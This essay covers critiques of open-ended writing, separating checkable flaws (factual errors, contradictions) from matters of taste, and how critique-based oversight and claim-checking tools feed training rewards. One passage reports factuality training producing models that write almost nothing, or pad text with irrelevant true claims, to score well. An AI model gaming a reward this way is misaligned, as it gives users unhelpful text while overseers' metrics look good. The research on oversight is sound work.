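# Objective flaws and matters of taste in critiques of open-ended writing

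## How written critiques are used to judge open-ended text

A critique is a written statement that a text has a particular fault. Teachers critique essays, editors critique manuscripts, and peer reviewers critique scientific papers. AI researchers now train language models to write critiques too, usually of text that a model has produced. Some critiques report a mistake that any careful reader can confirm, such as a wrong date or a sentence that contradicts an earlier one. Others rest on judgement. One reader may find the opening of an essay flat while another finds it calm, and neither has overlooked anything. A human author can ignore a critique of this second kind. The distinction matters more when critiques help decide what a model learns, because training will push the model away from whatever the accepted critiques object to, whether or not it was a fault.

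### Text without an answer key

Open-ended writing, such as a summary, essay, report or story, has many acceptable versions and no answer key. Two good summaries of the same court judgment may not share a sentence. Most open-ended writing must still satisfy a request, meaning the instructions given to the writer. Often it also has a source, meaning a document or body of facts that it must not misreport. A summary has both, while a short story usually has only a request.

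Code and mathematics are easier to score than open-ended text, which matters for training. Much of the recent progress in them came from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the reward can come from tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. For a competition problem in mathematics it can come from the known answer, and for a formal proof from software that checks every step. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei argues that tests and answer keys are useful because somebody does the hard work once, in advance, and each check then takes very little effort. The first condition he lists for a task to be easy to train on is "objective truth", by which he means that everyone agrees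 what good solutions are.

A program cannot grade open-ended writing by comparing it with a correct answer. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) lists originality, emotional resonance and narrative coherence among the standards for creative writing, and none of these has a correct value to check a story against. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, cite a count in which open-ended requests, including advice and explanations as well as fiction, make up 56.4 per cent of real use of models.

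Open-ended text is hard to judge even with a model answer, because a good summary may differ from that answer in every sentence. Scoring the text against a rubric, a written list of criteria that are usually weighted, goes further. But *RLAC* (2025), which sets out a training method for free-form text, identifies two obstacles. The list of things a text must get right can be too long to write down or check; an eight-sentence biography can easily contain thirty separate factual claims. The best way to combine the items into one score also changes from request to request.

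### From a critique to a reward

In critique-based oversight, critics point out faults in a model's output, and evaluators judge whether the critics are right. They answer a series of narrow questions instead of judging how good the whole text is, and their judgments are used to supervise the model.

Suppose a model is given the minutes of a town council meeting and asked to summarise what the council decided about a new bridge. A critic, which may be a person or a model (even the one that wrote the summary), reads the minutes, the request and the summary and writes a critique. For example, the critic might write, "The summary states that the council approved the bridge, but the minutes record a vote of seven to four against it." An evaluator, also a person or a model, then decides whether to uphold the critique. The summary may lose marks for each upheld critique, or the evaluator may use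 the critiques as an aid in giving the summary an overall rating. Either way, training can use the resulting number as the reward.

Critiques have to be narrow to be useful for judging open-ended text. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an OpenAI experiment in which models wrote critiques of summaries. To train the models, OpenAI hired people to write example critiques and told them to keep each one to a single issue and avoid broad remarks such as "This answer could be better." The same people graded each fault as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one below it. In a separate task, judges read the question, the answer and a critique, then decided whether the critique was valid and helpful.

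*RLAC* reduces the procedure to one check per text. For example, a model writes a biography of Michael Jackson, and the critic picks one claim in it that is likely to be wrong. An outside validator checks whether the biography contains the claim and whether Wikipedia supports it. If the claim is false, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the writer 0; otherwise the writer receives 1 and the critic 0. Training then makes the writer more likely to produce biographies that pass the check, and the critic more likely to pick claims that fail it.

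A single check can be enough to test a whole biography if a critic chooses which criterion to check. Let R(s, a, c) equal 1 if the text a, an answer to the request s, meets the criterion c, and 0 if it does not. The text is fully correct only if R equals 1 for every criterion, which is the same as saying that the minimum of R over all the criteria is 1. If a critic can find the criterion with the lowest value, the others don't need to be checked. Training therefore becomes a contest over the expected value of R(s, a, c), in which the writer chooses a to raise it and the critic chooses c to lower it. Real critics miss flaws, so a text that passes may still fail a criterion the critic did not choose.

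Other methods send the critique back to the model that wrote the text. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), which covers creative writing and research reports, that model revises its first version after receiving the critique, and the critic trains alongside it. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) applies a related idea to stories. Its reward model writes out its reasons, whereas earlier reward models returned only a score or preference.

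### Why checking should be easier than finding

Using critiques is worthwhile only if judging a critique takes less skill or effort than judging the text unaided. The hope that it does goes back at least to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike, Krueger and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind. The paper proposed training a model on people's feedback until it could predict their judgements, then using its predictions as the reward for a second model. The proposal assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike gave everyday examples of this in a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match that they could not play in, and shoppers can choose between smartphones that they could not build. Motwani and colleagues apply the idea to fiction, where a writer has to search an enormous space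 of possible stories but a judge only has to rank a few.

Critiques also rely on the assumption that checking work is easier than producing it. They are used because judging a long text can itself be too hard. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the examples of finding every bug in a large body of code and every factual error in a long essay. Evaluators who miss errors will reward text that merely looks right, and the model may learn to produce more of it. A critic searches for the errors, so the evaluator only has to confirm them. Leike argued that if somebody tells you which input makes a program fail and which line is responsible, checking the report is much easier than discovering the bug.

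*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a model was asked for a Python function that opens a file only if the file is inside a directory named /safedir. The model's solution tested whether the file's full path starts with the name of that directory. The critic, another model, objected that a directory with a similar name would defeat the test. One failing input is enough to confirm the objection. The path /safedir_old/passwords.txt starts with the right characters, so the function opens the file even though it is outside /safedir. An input like this is a witness, the evidence a critic supplies so that others can check the critique. Without the critique, the evaluator would have had to suspect that line of code unprompted.

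In the council example, the witness is the line of the minutes that records the vote. A reader with the critique only has to compare that line with one sentence of the summary, while a reader without it has to check every sentence of the summary against minutes that may run to eighty pages.

Leike and colleagues, and later Saunders and colleagues, framed the argument in terms of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how hard they are to solve and to check. Ordinary evaluation resembles the statement ∃x φ(x), meaning there is a text x that passes the evaluator's check φ. The model finds x and the evaluator only computes φ. Adding a critic gives ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), meaning there is a text x that passes the check against every possible critique y. The evaluator still checks only one text and one critique at a time, but in the theory, a judge of limited power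 who can rely on such an exchange can settle harder problems than they could check alone.

The assumption that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one has known exceptions. A bare "yes" takes no effort to write, but checking it can take as much work as answering the question from scratch. Leike and colleagues expected evaluation to become easier again once the evaluator also asks for an explanation. Wei observes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change, where judging the plan raises economic questions, and judging the answers to those may require predictions about the climate.

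### Complaints with nothing to settle them

In each of those exceptions, checking is difficult, but an evaluator with more time, expertise or help would get further. Suppose the same evaluator is given a different critique of the council summary: "The opening is dull." Rereading the opening, the request and the minutes won't settle whether "The council met on Tuesday evening" is dull, however long the evaluator spends. If the procedure requires a verdict, the evaluator will still give one, and it will enter the reward in the same way as the verdict on the vote. But it will record the evaluator's preference, and another competent evaluator might well have reached the opposite verdict. The construction above assumes that R(s, a, c) and φ(x, y) have values for evaluators to discover, and in this case there may be no such value.

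Proposals for using critiques have covered both objective flaws and matters of taste from the start. Leike and colleagues imagined training a model to write a fantasy novel, with an assistant to help the person judging it. The assistant would check spelling and grammar and assess the flow of the prose, and they didn't distinguish between these kinds of task. Saunders and colleagues warned that critiques may make little sense as a training signal for more subjective tasks, where evaluators have differing preferences, and that a text to which nobody can object may then be impossible. For example, one reader may object to a plain opening and another to a colourful one. They still saw some use for critiques in such tasks, since a person who can rank ready-made critiques can fit a model to their own taste without having to find every fault first. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking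 at the Edge of Comprehension*, built a scheme for mathematics in which every critique must come with a witness, and named subjective evaluation as an area that lacks this structure.

The distinction between objective flaws and matters of taste applies to individual critiques, not to whole kinds of writing. A story can contain a flaw that anyone can confirm, such as a character who dies in chapter three and appears alive in chapter five. The complaint that the council summary is dull is a matter of taste, even though the summary is factual.

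A critique is checkable if a competent evaluator can settle it by a stated procedure from the text, the request, the source or the public record. When an evaluator has done so and upheld the critique, the fault is an objective flaw, such as the reversed vote in the council summary. A matter of taste is a fault on which competent, informed evaluators can disagree without any of them being mistaken. The standard example is a dull opening. These definitions are provisional, since it is not yet clear how much a "stated procedure" may leave to the evaluator's discretion, or how to classify a complaint that an argument is weak, which feels less personal than a complaint about dullness but less mechanical than one about a miscounted vote.

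Whether a fault is objective or a matter of taste doesn't determine how much it matters. A misspelt street name in the council summary would be an objective flaw, but pointing it out would be a nitpick, a critique that is true or defensible but too minor to affect a fair judgement of the text. A lifeless novel may have no provable flaws. A supervisor who counted only objective flaws would mark down the summary and pass the novel.

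Two questions remain. How much of the criticism that people and models make of writing can be checked? If a large part of it cannot, what should those who train models using critiques do with that part?

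## How to tell whether a critique can be checked

An evaluator with enough skill and time can check a critique that meets three conditions. The critique must identify the sentence, passage or omission it objects to. It must rest on a standard, other than the critic's own reaction, for what the text should have done. It must also give enough evidence for the evaluator to see that the text falls short of that standard without repeating the critic's search.

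The critique that the council summary reverses the vote can be checked by comparing the summary's sentence about approval with the minutes. The complaint that the summary's opening is dull also identifies a passage, but there is no standard to check the complaint against, so the critic can cite only the opening itself as evidence.

A critique can be checked against several standards. Readers can check a summary's accuracy against its source, and the accuracy of a text without a source against the public record. They can compare a text with the request to see whether it covers what was asked for. Some errors can be checked against the text itself, such as a dead character who reappears two chapters later. Most other standards are conventions, such as spelling. In one sample from Saunders and colleagues, a summary called property rights and religious freedom "foremost principals", and the model's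 critique was that the word should be "principles", which any dictionary confirms.

The standard also has to apply to the text being critiqued. A critic could claim that every good essay opens with a question and quote this essay's opening statement as evidence of a flaw. The evaluator can confirm the quotation, but the rule is only the critic's preference. If the request had asked for an opening question, the same critique would be checkable. Most of the difficulty comes from conventions, because one that binds a legal brief may not apply to a short story, and evaluators have to use some discretion in deciding which ones the writer had to follow.

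### The formal version

Marro and colleagues define several of these parts precisely, in order to compare models on mathematics too hard for people to check in full. A witness, w, is an object that certifies an error in an answer and that somebody can verify from a short excerpt. A verifier, V, has a limited budget, B, of time or effort. Given a question q and an answer a, the verifier runs a check, written Check_V(w; q, a, B), which returns upheld, rejected or unresolved. A critique is a claim together with a witness that is enough for the verifier to evaluate the claim, and the critique is valid if the result is "upheld".

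The verifier must be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness, but it may fail to confirm a valid one. An upheld critique therefore shows that the answer is wrong. An answer with no upheld critiques may still be wrong, because the critics may have missed a flaw or the verifier may have failed to confirm one they found.

The definition doesn't include a standard because every answer in mathematics is judged by the same one. Writing has no such shared standard, so a critic has to name one. Without it, soundness has no meaning, because there is no way to distinguish a valid witness to dullness from an invalid one.

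Marro and colleagues allow three types of claim, and each has a counterpart in writing. An incorrectness claim identifies a specific error, such as the reversed vote. An ill-posedness claim is that the question is contradictory, or ambiguous in a way that changes the answer. A request for a fifty-word summary that names every speaker is ill-posed if sixty people spoke, and the attendance list is the witness. An obscurity claim is that the answer leaves out something the verifier needs to check it within the budget. For example, a report might attribute a surprising figure to "recent research" without identifying the research. The reader may be unable to test the figure but can still check that the reference is missing.

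In this scheme, an upheld claim of incorrectness or obscurity counts against the model that gave the answer. An upheld claim that the question is ill-posed removes the question from the comparison, and unresolved disputes are dropped too. The scheme rejects claims that concern only style and records them separately from false claims. A reward for writing could use the same distinctions. It shouldn't penalize the writer for a defect in the request, or turn an "unresolved" verdict into a yes or no just because the scoring formula requires a number.

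### Eight critiques of one summary

Real critiques often have some of the four parts and lack others. Saunders and colleagues published randomly selected samples in which a model answered a question about a passage and then criticised its own answer. One question was what a news article said about measures against the coronavirus. The model's seven-sentence answer covered a Los Angeles convention centre being turned into a field hospital, the Navy medical ship Mercy, the city's use of the ship to move people away from virus hotspots, new shelters for homeless people, an infected homeless person found at a beach, an appeal to hotel owners for rooms, and a rise in hate crimes against Asians.

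The model wrote eight critiques and gave each a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a human evaluator would mark the critique helpful, meaning both valid and useful. The last column below shows the results of the four-part test.

| Critique (shortened) | Model's score | Human label | Can an evaluator check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last sentence is irrelevant | 0.892 | Helpful | Yes, against the request |
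| The article doesn't claim that the ship moves people away from hotspots | 0.779 | Helpful | Yes, against the article |
| The answer includes extraneous information | 0.654 | Helpful | Only after finding a target |
| The answer has a lot of unnecessary information | 0.514 | Helpful | Only after finding a target |
| The ship is irrelevant to the question | 0.507 | Not helpful | Depends on the meaning of "measures" |
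| The answer mentions facts extraneous to the question | 0.390 | Helpful | Only after finding a target |
| This is inaccurate and should go | 0.264 | Not helpful | No, it names no target |
| Rephrase the first sentence to show what the city is working towards | 0.155 | Helpful | No, it has no standard |

The critique about the ship's use is the clearest case. It concerns the third sentence, which can be checked against the article. The critic supplied no quotation, though, and a quotation can't fully prove that something is absent from the article. The best evidence would be the article's account of what the ship was for, but a careful evaluator would still look through the rest. This wouldn't take long here, because most passages in the dataset had fewer than about 1,500 words. Confirming the same critique of a summary of a long official inquiry could take days.

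A complaint about accuracy is not automatically checkable. "This is inaccurate and should be omitted" sounds factual, but "this" could refer to any of the seven sentences. The critique may be true, since the sentence about the ship's use seems to be wrong. But to confirm it, the evaluator would have to check the whole answer against the article, which is the work a critique is supposed to save.

The three complaints about unnecessary information don't specify which information is unnecessary either, yet the evaluator marked all of them helpful. This is probably because a reader of seven sentences soon notices the one about hate crimes and infers that the complaints refer to it. That would be much harder in a long report.

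The request to rephrase the first sentence doesn't state a fault. It implies that the sentence should have explained the city's aim, but the question asked what the measures were. The model gave this critique its lowest score, but the human evaluator marked it helpful, perhaps because the change would improve the answer. A suggestion can be good advice even if another evaluator couldn't confirm it.

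Two critiques about irrelevance received opposite labels, and the difference between their targets explains why. A rise in hate crimes is not a measure against a virus on any ordinary reading. A hospital ship that takes in patients is one if "measures" includes medical capacity, but not if the word covers only rules such as closures and distancing. The evaluator seems to have preferred the broader reading. Someone who found both readings reasonable could have treated the disagreement as a sign that the question was ambiguous.

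The next sample in the collection is more troubling. Asked what is strange about a story, the model answered that it takes place in a world with an eighth day. A critique saying that the answer could mention the Transitioners, a group in the story, was labelled helpful, but three critiques saying that it should mention them were labelled unhelpful. Anyone can confirm that the answer omits the Transitioners, but whether it should have included them depends on how full an answer the question calls for, which the question doesn't indicate. The choice between "could" and "should" may have affected the labels, but it doesn't settle whether the answer needed to mention the group.

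We can't tell from labels like these which critiques can be checked, because each label combines a verdict on validity with one on usefulness. "Not helpful" may mean that a critique is false, or that it is true but trivial. The eight critiques also miss a checkable flaw in the coronavirus answer. Its fourth sentence begins "He also said", although the answer hasn't mentioned any man who might be speaking. The sixth begins "He urged", which read literally means that the infected person from the beach was appealing to hotel owners. Readers can confirm this fault from the answer alone.

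### Agreement is a separate matter

Asking several people whether they agree with a critique is an imperfect way to tell whether it can be checked. Agreement and checkability often go together, but people can also agree on a matter of taste or disagree about a checkable fact.

| | Most readers agree | Readers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkable** | The summary says that the council approved the bridge, and the minutes record a defeat. | The summary says that a drug prevents deaths, and the trial's margin of error includes no effect at all. |
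| **Not checkable** | The summary opens with 400 words on the seating plan, and a critic calls this dull. | The summary opens with "The council met on Tuesday evening", and a critic calls this dull. |

Most people have never learned to read a statistical margin of error, so ordinary readers might disagree about the drug critique even though a statistician could quickly determine who is right. Evaluators can also all agree with a critique that is wrong, such as one that "corrects" an accurate sentence to match a popular myth.

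The opposite case is a taste that nearly everyone shares. The Scottish philosopher David Hume observed in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, level with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. But no line in either poet's work proves the ranking the way a meeting's minutes prove the result of a vote.

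Whether a critique can be checked affects how a scheme can use panels. Marro and colleagues accept a unanimous verdict from a panel of model judges and send other cases to people. That is reasonable in mathematics, where each judge has a witness to check. If the same panel considered whether an opening was dull, unanimity would show only that the judges shared a preference, as models trained on similar text may well do. A reward built from their verdicts would still look as reliable as one built from checked facts.

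### The evaluator and the budget

The drug critique becomes checkable when a statistician replaces the general reader. Whether a critique can be checked therefore depends on who evaluates it and what time and resources they have, so anyone who calls a critique uncheckable should be able to say for whom. The people who judged the hardest disputes for Marro and colleagues held master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including language models, and skip problems outside their competence. The work took about 90 hours in total.

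A good witness lowers the skill that the evaluator needs. When Marro and colleagues replaced their human judges with models, including GPT-3.5, by far the weakest at solving the problems, the rankings barely changed, with rank correlations between 0.98 and 1. These were mathematical disputes over a narrow point, so the result is weak evidence about judging prose. Saunders and colleagues tested a task closer to judging prose, adding supporting quotations to critiques of summaries. The quotations saved each evaluator slightly less than a minute, on a task that took about six minutes in one of their trials. Highlighting the words shared by the critique and the passage saved almost as much time. The texts were short, so the relevant lines were not very hard to find in the first place.

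An "unresolved" verdict can mean that the budget ran out too soon or, as with the dull opening, that no budget would have been enough. Whoever runs the scheme therefore has to ask what further evidence could have changed the result.

### Three views of what lies beyond checking

Whether it is worth asking more evaluators about an uncheckable critique depends on what their verdict means, because a larger panel improves the verdict only if there is a correct one to reach.

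Hume thought that judgments of taste could usually be right or wrong. He accepted that beauty is a feeling in the reader, not a property of the text, but held that some readers are better placed to have the appropriate feeling. A good judge has sound sense and a delicate taste, has practised on many works and compared them with one another, and is free of prejudice. Hume called the joint verdict of such judges "the true standard of taste and beauty". On this view, a critic who finds an opening dull could be mistaken, for example because he has read very little of that kind of writing or dislikes its author.

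Hume illustrated delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key is a witness in almost exactly the sense that Marro and colleagues use the word. It proves that the tasters had detected something real, though it doesn't prove that leather spoils wine. He added that if no one had emptied the barrel, the men's taste would have been just as good but much harder to prove. So a critique without a witness may still be perceptive.

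Hume hoped that principles of art could settle disputes between critics, as the key in the barrel settled the one about the wine. One shows a doubting critic a principle, illustrates it with examples whose effect he admits, and then shows that it also applies to the disputed passage. This can persuade only someone who already accepts the examples. Readers have also often called Hume's account circular, arguing that we recognise good judges by their liking for good works. Hume had already argued that whether someone has sense, practice and freedom from prejudice is a question of fact, open to argument like any other. The barrel story suggests one test, which is to see who detects an ingredient known to be there.

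Even Hume thought that no standard could decide between some preferences. He thought that a reader may well prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that some readers like concise prose while others like ornament. He called such preferences innocent. The dispute about the council summary's plain opening could easily come from a difference of this kind.

In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), the philosopher Max Kölbel defined a faultless disagreement as one in which A believes a proposition p, B believes not-p, and neither has made a mistake. The definition of a matter of taste relies on the same idea, but there is a simple argument that such disagreements are impossible. Let p be "the opening is dull". If p is true, B believes something untrue, and if p is not true, A does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake either way.

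One response is to accept the conclusion and say that somebody is wrong even if nobody can ever discover who. Kölbel objected that this ignores an obvious difference in behavior: people who disagree about how many others are in a room assume that one of them has miscounted and count again, but people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty don't look for an error. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu, 2020) defends a milder version, in which one party may believe something false although both have followed the proper norms for forming beliefs. That fits two conscientious evaluators who reach opposite conclusions from incomplete records. Kölbel found it puzzling as an account of taste, since it implies that a fully informed person can reason without error and still arrive at a falsehood.

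Kölbel argued against the view that "the opening is dull" only means "I find it dull", which would imply that two readers who give opposite verdicts aren't really disagreeing. He pointed out that someone who changes her mind about a painter can say that her old opinion of him was false, while still saying truly that she used to prefer him. The opinion and the report of a preference must therefore be different beliefs. He proposed instead that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true *in one's own perspective*. Everyone's perspective has to give the same answer about the number of chairs in a room, but not about whether chocolate ice cream is tasty. This allows for faultless disagreement, but it makes truth relative, which many people won't accept. Kölbel still allowed that some opinions about taste are mistaken, so a reader who skimmed the opening, or confused it with another,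 can be wrong about it.

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), a book about inconsistency in professional decisions such as sentencing, places matters of judgement between matters of fact and matters of opinion. It distinguishes them by "the expectation of bounded disagreement" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide), meaning that people expect some disagreement but not an unlimited amount. A critique that the council summary spends too long on procedure seems to be a matter of judgement. If nine of the summary's ten sentences concern points of order, every evaluator should uphold the critique, and if only one does, none should. If four do, reasonable evaluators will differ.

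Noise here means unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman told Nesterak that the average squared error of a set of judgements equals the square of their bias plus the square of their noise. Suppose that three evaluators rate the severity of a fault at 2, 4 and 6, and the correct rating is 5. Their average is 4, so the bias is −1 and its square is 1. The average squared distance of the ratings from 4 is 8/3, which is the noise term. The two terms add up to 11/3, which is also the average of the squared errors 9, 1 and 1. Averaging many independent ratings removes most of the noise but leaves the bias unchanged.

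The calculation needs a correct rating. Without one, differences between evaluators' ratings aren't error, and averaging them doesn't bring anyone nearer the truth. If half the readers like plain openings and half like colourful ones, the average may describe an opening that neither half wants. Kahneman accepted this limit, saying that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical.

He recommended a noise audit, in which an organisation gives the same realistic case to several of its staff and measures how far their answers differ. At one insurance company, executives expected underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the difference was about 55 per cent. The audit doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it would be easy to run on critiques. It would measure how much evaluators vary, but whoever ran it would still have to decide whether to reduce that variation as noise or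 accept it as a difference in taste. Experts can disagree about that too, particularly when a critique concerns the strength of an argument.

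## Factual errors and contradictions

A wrong date is among the easiest faults to settle, since one line from a reliable document proves the error. Finding it can be harder, because a long report may contain hundreds of statements. Researchers have written programs that split a text into single claims, discard those that can't be checked, look for evidence about the rest, and mark each one as supported, contradicted or undecided.

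### Checking a text claim by claim

Suppose the council summary came with this background paragraph: "The old bridge, designed by Thomas Reed, opened in 1874. It is the handsomest structure in the county. Many experts consider it important to the town's growth." A program would split this into four claims, because the first sentence makes two. It would also replace each "it" with "the old bridge", so each claim makes sense on its own.

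The program next discards the opinion about the bridge's looks, since no document could show it to be true or false. It then searches for evidence about the remaining claims. The town archive holds a drawing of the bridge signed by Reed, which supports the claim about the designer, and a programme for the opening ceremony dated 1847, which contradicts the claim about the date, apparently because someone swapped two digits. The program can use this contradiction as a critique and cite the ceremony programme as evidence.

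The sentence about experts is harder to classify. It looks factual, but it doesn't name the experts or explain what "important" means, so an evaluator might find two local historians who admire the subject and still not know whether the claim is true. A strict filter would drop the sentence along with the opinion, while a looser one would keep it and the verdict would probably be "undecided".

The choice of filter changes the score for the same text. The usual measure is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. Without a filter, the paragraph scores one out of four. Dropping the opinion raises this to one out of three, and dropping the vague claim as well raises it to one out of two.

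FActScore, an influential program from 2023, had no filter for statements that cannot be verified. It was designed for biographies, where nearly every sentence states a fact. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, showed that this causes errors with other kinds of text. SAFE, a successor to FActScore, extracted "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number" as claims to verify. It also split one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, so a single fact could count several times. Song, Kim and Iyyer's own program, VeriScore, keeps only claims that describe a single event or state, with enough detail to identify the people, places and times involved. Three raters compared the claims extracted by SAFE and VeriScore, and preferred VeriScore's 93 per cent of the time.

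More recent filters are stricter. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news answers, requires each claim to stand alone, make one assertion, be specific enough to verify independently and keep the meaning of the original text. Without the last requirement, a program could shorten "The bridge may have opened in 1874" to "The bridge opened in 1874", and the writer would lose marks for a claim they never made. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduced Claimify, a program that identifies sentences with several plausible readings when the context doesn't settle which one is right.

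Critiques can be checked claim by claim, like the texts they criticise. *Peerify* (2026) splits peer reviewers' comments into single claims and filters out rhetorical questions, speculation and remarks nobody could verify. If a comment disputed a figure and complained about tone, only the claim about the figure would be left to check.

### Unsupported claims and false ones

Song and colleagues had three annotators judge 320 claims against search results to see how well people could do the checking. All three judged the same 50 claims and agreed on 82 per cent of them, so the task was fairly well defined. Of all 320 claims, the evidence supported 55 per cent and contradicted fewer than 3 per cent. The other 42 per cent were undecided, usually because no search result mentioned part of the claim or the connection between its parts. In a later example, the researchers searched extensively but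 found nothing for or against the claim that people in Japan saw stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868.

VeriScore counts undecided claims as failures, along with contradicted ones. This is a poor rule for a critic, since "I found no evidence for this" is a much weaker complaint than "this is false". For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on only 78 per cent of the claims, so their labels are not a perfect standard. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 per cent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 per cent of those it had rejected. A critic that called every rejected claim false would be wrong about a third of the time.

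The verdict also depends on which source the program checks. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points and the ranking of the models changed. Most of the biographies were no less accurate, but Wikipedia contained less information about their subjects.

Sources sometimes disagree. VeriScore's annotators found conflicting evidence for only seven of their 320 claims, but such conflicts may be more common in history or politics. For example, a county history might date a bridge's opening to 1849 when another source gives 1847. Further reading might show that the ceremony took place in 1847 and the first traffic crossed two years later, so a more specific claim would resolve the conflict. Historians who have read the same records may still disagree about why the bridge took so long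 to build. In that case, an evaluator can't uphold a critique that the text gives the wrong cause, but can uphold one that it presents a disputed explanation as settled.

Newer programs check claims with less computation but are still unreliable. *VeriFastScore* (2025) extracts and verifies claims in a single pass through a model. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to run the whole procedure, grouping related claims and reusing the evidence it finds. The model made about three searches per text, compared with about nineteen for VeriScore. On a set of texts labelled by people, the best version of EAVer still accepted 36 per cent of the unsupported claims, compared with 50 per cent for VeriScore and 42 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger general model working without search.

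These weaknesses matter more when the verdicts are used as a training reward. Amatya and colleagues trained the same small model with five published methods for improving factual accuracy, and none brought a substantial gain. The model from one method wrote biographies that averaged fewer than one claim each, and it had the highest precision because a very short text contains little that could be wrong. Another method rewarded supported claims even if they were irrelevant, and 36 per cent of the resulting biographies contained true statements that didn't address the request. The researchers trained with each method only once, on smaller budgets than its inventors had used, so the comparison doesn't prove that the methods can't work.

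To keep very short answers from scoring too well, evaluators usually combine precision with recall, a measure of how many supported claims the text makes. Suppose the evidence supports S of a text's T claims, and a typical answer has K claims. Precision is P = S/T, recall is R = min(1, S/K), and the combined score is 2PR/(P + R). With the opinion dropped, the bridge paragraph has S = 1 and T = 3. If K is 4, then P = 1/3, R = 1/4, and the score is 2/7, or about 0.29. But K is the median for the models being compared, and Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models could move the score of an identical text by more than 0.1.

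### Contradictions inside a text

A critic can find some errors without an outside source. If a report puts the cost of a new bridge at £4 million on page 2 and £6 million on page 9, the critic can point out the contradiction without knowing which figure is right. The evaluator only has to check that both sentences describe the same cost, and that one isn't, for example, a later estimate.

Readers can check fiction for contradictions even when it contains few claims about the real world. VeriScore found 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in model-written stories, compared with 2.08 in biographies. The stories averaged 34 sentences, so a typical one contained about one claim that a search could test. Readers can't look up an invented character's eye colour, but they can compare it with an earlier chapter. Readers of the Sherlock Holmes stories can see, for example, that Arthur Conan Doyle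 put Dr Watson's war wound in two different places.

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, defined such a continuity error formally. Let F be the set of propositions that are true in a story f. A proposition φ in F is a continuity error if the others imply that it is false:

isTrue(f, F \ {φ}) ⇒ isTrue(f, ¬φ)

Suppose a character dies in chapter three but appears alive in chapter five, and let φ be "she is alive in chapter five". The rest of the story implies that φ is false, but only if dead people stay dead, which few novels state. The researchers therefore extended the definition to include readers' background beliefs, as long as those beliefs hold in the world of the story. The belief that dead people stay dead may not hold in a ghost story.

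The researchers built a test by planting errors in old short stories, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends. A model divided each story into three acts, listed facts established in the first, chose a moderately important one, and rewrote the story as if that fact were false. The researchers then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. This usually produced a story that contradicted its own beginning, but sometimes the new version was still consistent, so at least three people judged each planted error. They accepted 207 out of about 300. The final test contained those 207 stories and an equal number of unaltered ones, averaging 731 words.

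Nine undergraduates studying English read a sample of the stories and correctly judged whether each contained an error 76 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They rarely misunderstood the stories, but they overlooked details. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also scored 76 per cent. On a second set of stories averaging about 2,700 words, the best model scored 61 per cent. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the models' scores are a poor guide to what a current model could find. The students' result is more useful because it shows that people can miss a contradiction in a text of two or three pages even when told to look for one, though two quotations are enough to confirm it once found.

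The models also reported errors that weren't there. Some treated a character's bluff as a contradiction, or objected to magic in a fairy tale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged an inconsistency when a character who had said he would not try any suit more than once tried on several different suits. A simpler program that compared every pair of sentences barely did better than guessing, because sentences that conflict in isolation are often compatible in context. For example, a door may be locked in one scene and open in the next because somebody unlocked it.

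Summaries can introduce contradictions that their sources don't have. In one fairy tale, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, but his brothers wake him and he chases the prince. A model's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon chased the prince when the dragon should have been asleep. Ahuja and colleagues used their best detector to look for such errors, and it flagged 45 per cent of the summaries by the most consistent model, compared with 31 per cent of the original stories. The rate for the original stories suggests that many of the flags were false positives, so the difference between the two rates is better evidence of errors introduced by summarizing than either rate alone.

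Writers also contradict themselves on purpose. An unreliable narrator is one whose account the reader has reason to doubt, often because the narrator's own statements conflict. Quoting two conflicting statements proves that the conflict exists, but not that it is a fault. To judge that, the evaluator needs evidence of its purpose. For example, another character may notice the discrepancy, the ending may explain it, or the request may have asked for a narrator who lies. Without such evidence, competent readers may disagree about whether the author made a mistake. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) tested six models and found that identifying such narrators was very difficult for them, which suggests that models are unlikely to settle these disagreements soon.

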